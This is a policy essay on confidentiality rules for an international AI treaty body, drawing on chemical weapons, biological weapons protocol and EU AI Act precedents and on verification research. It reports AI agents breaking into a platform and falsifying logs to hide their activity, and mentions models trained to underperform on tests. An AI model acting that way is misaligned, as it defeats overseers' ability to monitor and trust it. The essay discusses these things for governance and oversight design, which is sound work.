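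These clauses make promises but set out no procedures for keeping them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also left much of the detail for later, but its Annex required a classification system, rules for breaches and a body to settle disputes. Article X has no classification levels and no remedy for a developer whose data is leaked. It protects whistleblowers much more firmly, since anyone who reveals a protected informant's identity without authorisation violates the treaty.

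The technical literature is largely about a different problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI chips and enforce limits on them, covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. That is a reasonable division of labour, but confidentiality rules are mostly a response to those objections.

### The data such a body might hold

What a treaty body needs depends on what the treaty limits. Four kinds of AI developer data are the most likely candidates:

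| Data | What they contain | Who could misuse them | Nearest equivalent in the chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing declarations | Number, type and location of AI chips; electricity use; planned training runs | Rival developers; governments choosing targets for sabotage | Annual declarations |
| Training records | Sources of training data, methods, logs of what the chips did | Rival developers | Process flow diagrams |
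| Safety test results | Scores, the model's answers, ways of getting round its safeguards | Rivals, criminals, terrorists | Inspection reports and analyses of samples |
| Model weights | The trained model itself | Anyone with enough chips to run it | None; a chemical sample comes closest |

The OPCW's duty to request only the information it needs would work best in an AI treaty with numerical limits. An inspector checking a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has to know how much computing a training run used, but the company can reasonably refuse to explain which ideas made the model good. If the treaty instead banned models with dangerous abilities, almost anything about the training could be relevant, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its design. The developer would then have the right to withhold fewer secrets as unrelated.

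Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. To judge whether a project falls under such a restriction, inspectors would have to learn what the researchers are working on, and unpublished ideas are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Confidentiality rules would not remove this conflict, however they were written.

### Levels of harm that leave out the public

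The OPCW's three classification levels would be easy to copy, but the thresholds for them would not work as written, because they measure damage to the treaty, to member states and to their companies and citizens. A safety report might describe how testers got a model to help them break into a hospital's computers. Publishing it could do the developer very little harm and still endanger patients in any country.

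A government could argue that the existing wording covers such a report because its own national security is at stake. But it would not have to, and it might choose not to if the model were two years old and the company had stopped selling it. The classification could then lapse, or the government could agree to publication, while the method still worked on other companies' models.

The wording of the levels makes this worse, because it puts a small chance of very grave harm in the middle level, PROTECTED. A method with a one per cent chance of helping someone kill thousands of people would go there, although most people would want it at the highest level.

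A new treaty could add a separate test that puts information in the top level if someone could plausibly use it to cause mass harm, whatever its commercial value. The head of the treaty body should be able to raise a government's chosen level on this ground, but not lower it. Governments would lose some control, but they should find this easier to accept than a general power to reclassify because it could only make their information more secret.

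Secrecy can also endanger the public. The OPCW cannot publish information about a particular country without its consent, which does little harm when the information is a factory's output. Suppose the AI body found that a model with millions of users would help beginners attack water systems, and the developer's government refused consent to protect a company it favored. Under the OPCW's rules, the body could tell other governments but not the people who use the model or run the waterworks. An AI treaty therefore needs to let the body warn the public without revealing how the attack works.

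The rules for documents made from other documents apply almost unchanged to data from AI developers. A developer's chip numbers, electricity use and building schedule might each be harmless, but together they could show when its next model will appear, so a report combining them would need a higher level than its sources. A report that quotes a model's answers would need at least the level of those answers, because a competitor can train its own model on a large collection of such answers.

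### Readers that are not people

The need-to-know rule works well for data from AI developers. An analyst who checks electricity figures has no reason to see test results. The OPCW requires written, case-by-case permission for access to its most sensitive files, and the same rule would suit training records.

However, the rule assumes a human reader. An AI body's staff would probably use AI systems to go through logs too long to read themselves. If an outside company supplied the system, one developer's records could end up on another developer's servers. The body would have to approve AI tools as it approves people, run them on its own isolated machines and erase any data they retain after each task.

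An AI body also could not rely on access logs as heavily as the OPCW does. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The body should keep its logs on a separate system where entries can be added but never changed, since an intruder might be software that can predict what investigators will look for.

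### Sending declarations to rival governments

The rule that every member receives every other member's declarations is the hardest to apply to AI developers. A chemical declaration reveals little about how a plant works, whereas the amount and location of an AI developer's computing power are themselves strategic secrets.

Trump described the difficulty after his September meeting with President Xi, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When the two leaders met again on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This agreement does not require either country to reveal a company's data.

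Governments can also have a financial stake in AI developers. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere in 2026, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A government that partly owns or subsidises a developer has an obvious use for the declarations of that developer's competitors, and a treaty body could hardly check what the government did with them.

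The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better model. Its standard inspection agreements bar it from sharing information it collects in one country with other states, apart from specific details it may give its governing board. An AI body could likewise send every member its conclusions and worldwide totals, and keep each developer's figures to itself.

The objection is that rivals would have to trust the body's judgement. Scher and colleagues let the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently because they expect neither to rely on an international secretariat. Developers would most want to keep the evidence from the governments most anxious to see it. Joint inspections could ease this problem. Under Article X, both the country under inspection and the country that requested it must approve the inspectors, so each side would have people it accepted at the inspection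 without receiving the files afterwards.

### Leaving the weights where they are

The OPCW's option of keeping sensitive drawings in locked storage at the plant suits model weights better than it suits drawings. Inspectors could not usefully read the weights. They need to run the model, which they can do on the developer's machines, so their organization would never hold the weights and could not lose them.

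Software can also make it easy to detect whether a dishonest host has swapped what is in storage between visits. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors can take the hash away without learning anything useful about the weights, then recalculate it on their next visit. If the codes match, the file is the same. Inspectors would still have to establish that the company's customers are using that model.

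The developer's own security then becomes the main defence. For weights that could help someone build a weapon, the treaty should set a compulsory storage standard instead of copying the OPCW's loose wording on storage at the plant, and it should let inspectors check compliance. Developers would object to the cost of these measures, but the treaty should still include them.

The OPCW's rule that the host receives copies of what inspectors gather would damage AI inspections. If a treaty body tests a model with secret questions and leaves the host a copy, the company can train its next model to answer those questions safely without making it safer on others. The body therefore has to keep its questions secret from the developer, which also keeps its weights secret from the body. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest combining open infrastructure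 with secret test content, and running sensitive calculations in a neutral data centre that both sides have examined.

### Inspectors who may soon work for a competitor

An AI treaty body would need people who understand how developers train large models. Many of them would come from those companies and might expect to go back.

A five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's is probably long enough for many of a developer's commercial secrets, because training methods that are valuable today may be obsolete or widely known when it expires. It is too short for information that could help someone make a weapon, because that information may be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now. The agreement should therefore have no time limit for such information.

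The bigger risk comes in the first months. An inspector who joins a competitor soon after examining a developer's training records will remember what worked and may use it without ever disclosing a document, so investigators would find it very hard to prove a breach. A more practical rule would be a paid bar on former inspectors working on model development for a competitor for a year or two. This would make the inspection body more expensive and might still put off the best candidates, but relying on secrecy agreements alone would give developers good reason to refuse entry.

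The OPCW's rule on financial interests, which exempts most shareholdings, also needs tightening. Developers commonly pay employees partly in shares, so a new inspector might own a lot of stock in a former employer. Inspectors should have to sell such shares before inspecting AI developers, or work on something else.

The treaty would also have to specify what an inspector may do if the agency suppresses a finding. At the OPCW, passing internal documents to outsiders is a breach whatever the motive, a rule it applied to two former inspectors in the Douma case. Article X instead protects people who report suspected violations to the agency or to a member government, and voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them. Read broadly, this could cover one of the agency's own employees who took evidence to a government. That would make a cover-up harder, but it would also give any government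 a way to obtain a rival's secrets from a sympathetic inspector. A reasonable compromise would let staff take complaints to an independent panel with the right clearances, and protect them from punishment for doing so.

### Claims after a leak

At the OPCW, a company harmed by a confidentiality breach can neither file a complaint nor claim compensation from the organisation. AI developers are unlikely to accept the same limits without protest. They signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, so a direct right to complain would fit how governments already deal with them.

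A developer's loss could easily exceed the treaty body's budget, so unlimited liability is no more realistic for that body than for the OPCW. Member states could create a fund for smaller losses, paid for by fees on large training runs, and let developers claim from it without proving which employee was responsible. Home governments could cover larger losses, as the United States promises to do for its chemical companies.

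Compensation would not undo a leak. A rival that steals a chemical process still needs a plant, raw materials and engineers before it can sell anything. Someone who copies model weights needs only suitable computers, can give copies to others at almost no cost, and can remove many of the safeguards. A court order could not recover every copy. The people harmed might also have no connection with the developer, and the chemical treaty's remedies give private victims no claim of their own.

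The best remedy is therefore to give the body as little data as possible. The rules for handling a leak should also put a fast response ahead of finding who is responsible. At the OPCW, the Director-General must immediately notify the governments and staff involved, but has no similar duty to notify the company. An AI developer needs to be told first, because it can change passwords, disconnect servers or block a dangerous method while investigators are still looking for the culprit.

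### A test report from submission to leak

Suppose a developer has tested how well a new model can help people break into computer networks. Its 80-page report gives an overall score, describes the tests, and ends with an appendix of the prompts that got past the model's safeguards and the answers it gave. Suppose also that an AI treaty requires developers to include such reports in their annual declarations, and that it copies the OPCW's confidentiality rules unchanged.

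The developer sends the report to its own government, where an official considers the damage a leak might do. A leak would embarrass the company and might teach a competitor something about its testing, but the company plans to replace the model within a year. The official classifies the report at the middle level, PROTECTED, for two years, but nobody has considered what a criminal could do with the appendix.

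Managers at the treaty body's headquarters give three analysts access to the report. The analysts write a short evaluation, which also becomes PROTECTED because it draws on the report. The body then sends the report to every member government, as its rules on declarations require. Within a month, officials in dozens of ministries can read the appendix, and the body knows little about how most of those ministries store it.

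Eight months later, the appendix appears on a website. One of the three analysts has since joined a rival developer and is the first suspect. The logs show that the analyst opened the file often, but the job required that. The leak could just as well have come from a ministry, the developer's own staff or an intruder.

The developer cannot file a complaint, so it persuades its government to file one. The head of the treaty body opens an investigation and asks the governments that received the report how they handled it. Several reply with short letters saying that their standards meet the treaty's requirements. After three months, investigators send a progress report explaining why they have not finished.

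By then the leak has already caused harm. The developer runs the model on its own servers and blocks the published prompts within two days, but some of the prompts also work on other companies' models. Those companies learn of the leak from the news because the rules provide for warning only governments and staff. Criminals use the prompts on one of those models to break into a hospital network.

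If investigators prove that the former analyst was responsible, the treaty body can reprimand the analyst, refuse to employ them again and withhold any money it still owes them. It might also waive their immunity so that a court can hear a criminal case. The developer can claim nothing from the body. The hospital belongs to neither side of the dispute. Its government could try to raise the matter, but would first have to show that a leak of another country's information gave it a claim.

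Splitting the report at the start would have been better. The overall score and a plain description of the tests could go into a public repository, as the Paris Call envisages. The treaty body could hold the detailed scores and send members only its conclusion. The prompts and answers could stay with the developer, where the analysts would read them on an offline computer and take away a hash to detect later changes.

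This would not have stopped a dishonest analyst from remembering a few prompts, but it would have ruled out dozens of ministries as possible sources. However, the body's analysts would have to travel to recheck an answer. A developer could also hide an alarming result by leaving it out of the appendix before anyone calculated the hash, so the body would still need to run some tests of its own.

### The biological weapons protocol

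Negotiators have tried before to apply the chemical rules to another field. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate, and in the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol to add one. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the protocol's confidentiality provisions as they stood in February 2000. Much of their structure came from the chemical treaty, including the need-to-know rule, coded names for facilities and a Confidentiality Commission.

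The draft also corrected several weaknesses that an AI treaty would inherit if it copied the chemical Annex:

- Secrecy agreements would have bound former staff for an unlimited period.
- A government could have refused to let a particular staff member see confidential information about activities under its control. The chemical rules give it notice but no veto.
- Outside experts could have received confidential information only with the explicit consent of the government concerned.
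- Either the government that supplied the information or the one it referred to could have classified it.
- The organisation could not have handled any confidential data until the Conference had approved the full confidentiality rules.

The protocol would also have let a government bring a dispute when a breach had damaged one of its companies or citizens, and take it to the Commission if 60 days of consultation failed. Companies still could not have brought disputes themselves. The negotiators had not agreed whether the organisation's immunity could be waived, so they left those words in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text.

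In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly on the ground that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and the talks collapsed. This does not show that the confidentiality provisions failed, because the United States also doubted that inspections could catch a biological weapons programme. Even a small risk to secrets is hard to justify if inspections would detect little. The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty, so better secrecy rules would help it only if its inspections were likely to find violations.

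The draft's veto over staff would be especially useful between the United States and China, because each could keep the other's nationals away from its developers' files. But a government that used the veto freely could exclude the most capable analysts. Limiting the number of refusals, or requiring governments to accept a replacement within a fixed time, would reduce that risk.

### The European Union's approach

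The European Commission is the closest existing example of a supranational body with power over AI developers' data. The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, so the Commission does not have to go through a national government to obtain a document.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over information. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Under Article 92 it can also evaluate a model itself, for example through the interface that the company's business customers use, which doesn't require possessing the weights. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

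Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests and the integrity of their own investigations. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, must secure them against cyberattack and must delete them once they no longer need them. The OPCW's rules have no comparable general duty to delete. A treaty body should copy this one, because a five-year-old training record may still be worth stealing even though inspectors have no use for it. Unlike the OPCW's rules, Article 78 contains no classification levels.

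| | Chemical weapons rules | Draft biological weapons protocol, February 2000 | EU rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the company | Its government | Its government | The Commission, directly |
| Secrecy after staff leave | Five-year agreement, with an open-ended duty in the Annex | Agreement with no time limit | Duty in the EU's founding treaties with no time limit |
| Can the company claim from the body? | No | No; its government could bring a dispute | Yes, in the EU's courts |

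The right to damages is the largest difference. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. A developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, and show that the breach caused an actual loss.

The courts have applied this to leaks. Stanley Adams gave the Commission evidence of anticompetitive conduct by his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The company later identified him from documents the Commission had handed over. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless. A public body can evidently be liable for its mistakes and still handle sensitive investigations.

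The remaining difficulty for developers is proving who leaked their data. In 2024 the same court ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to pay €2,000 to a man whose private messages had leaked after it examined his phones for Slovak investigators. He did not have to prove whether Europol or Slovakia was the source. That rule depends on Europol's legislation, so it would not automatically help a developer whose test report had passed between the Commission and a national regulator. It would be a good rule for an AI treaty, under which several bodies might handle the same file and the victim could not inspect any of them.

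Parts of the EU model would be hard to adopt elsewhere. It relies on courts that can bind the Commission and on member states that already accept those courts. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a foreign tribunal decide what it owes for a security leak. A group of countries on friendlier terms with each other could agree to this more easily.

### Checking compliance without collecting the data

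Most of these problems would shrink if a treaty body could check a developer's claims without receiving the underlying information. A body that learned only whether the rules were followed would have much less to classify, share or leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 mechanisms for checking rules on large-scale AI, with the aim of protecting companies' intellectual property, state secrets and the personal data in training sets.

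*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how part of such a check could work. During training, the developer records hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. The checker later picks a small piece of the training, covering certain layers of the model and certain steps. Secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner, then:

1. loads the saved state and confirms that it matches the recorded hashes;
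2. repeats the calculations for that piece;
3. compares the result with what the developer recorded, allowing for small numerical differences;
4. reports a pass or a fail.

The checker learns whether the records are consistent without seeing the weights. But a company could keep perfect records of one training run and hide another, so somebody still has to account for all of its chips. The method also depends on trusting the secure hardware, which is harder if the hardware comes from a company in the rival's country.

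*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the trust problem with a schematic design for a device that would capture and process the traffic on a data centre's network connections, so that both sides could verify it later. The device would provide raw evidence of how a company used its chips, and other methods would have to determine from it whether the company followed the rules.

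Another cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove that its training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP and disclose nothing about the data or method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's assessment that such proofs take too much computation for a large training run. He proposed that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers and run the checks there.

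Proofs are more advanced for models already in use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to detect when a company answers a request with a model that behaves substantially differently from the one it promised. This could help inspectors confirm that customers receive the model the inspectors tested. The paper calls its main security guarantee relatively limited because it covers only the substitution of another model, although the method also resisted some natural attacks of other kinds. The paper also assumes that the company trained the original model correctly.

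None of these methods can establish whether a model is dangerous. A proof can show that a particular model was given a particular test, but the model may score badly because someone trained it to hide an ability. Harack and colleagues list such deliberate underperformance among the open problems of model evaluation, and they discuss in an appendix who checks the evaluators when a test is private.

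They judge that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that this would probably be possible after about five years of serious effort. It would require special hardware in data centres and a shared facility that could run private calculations. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the necessary infrastructure as unfinished, listing secure evaluation infrastructure among its research topics.

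A neutral data centre would also recreate many of the problems it was meant to avoid. Developers would send it encrypted weights or training records, and a government might bribe one of the technicians who maintain its machines. The treaty would still have to specify who may enter, what staff owe after they leave and who pays if something leaks. Much less information would be exposed, but the building would be an exceptionally attractive target.

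Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, until the verification technology is ready, greater access can often substitute for it, for example through physical inspections of data centres. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore probably rely at first on inspectors visiting buildings, reading records and running tests on the developer's machines. Its negotiators would need rules for what inspectors may see, copy and disclose. The chemical treaty's rules would be a useful first draft once the negotiators had corrected the thresholds of harm, the sharing of declarations and the treatment of companies.
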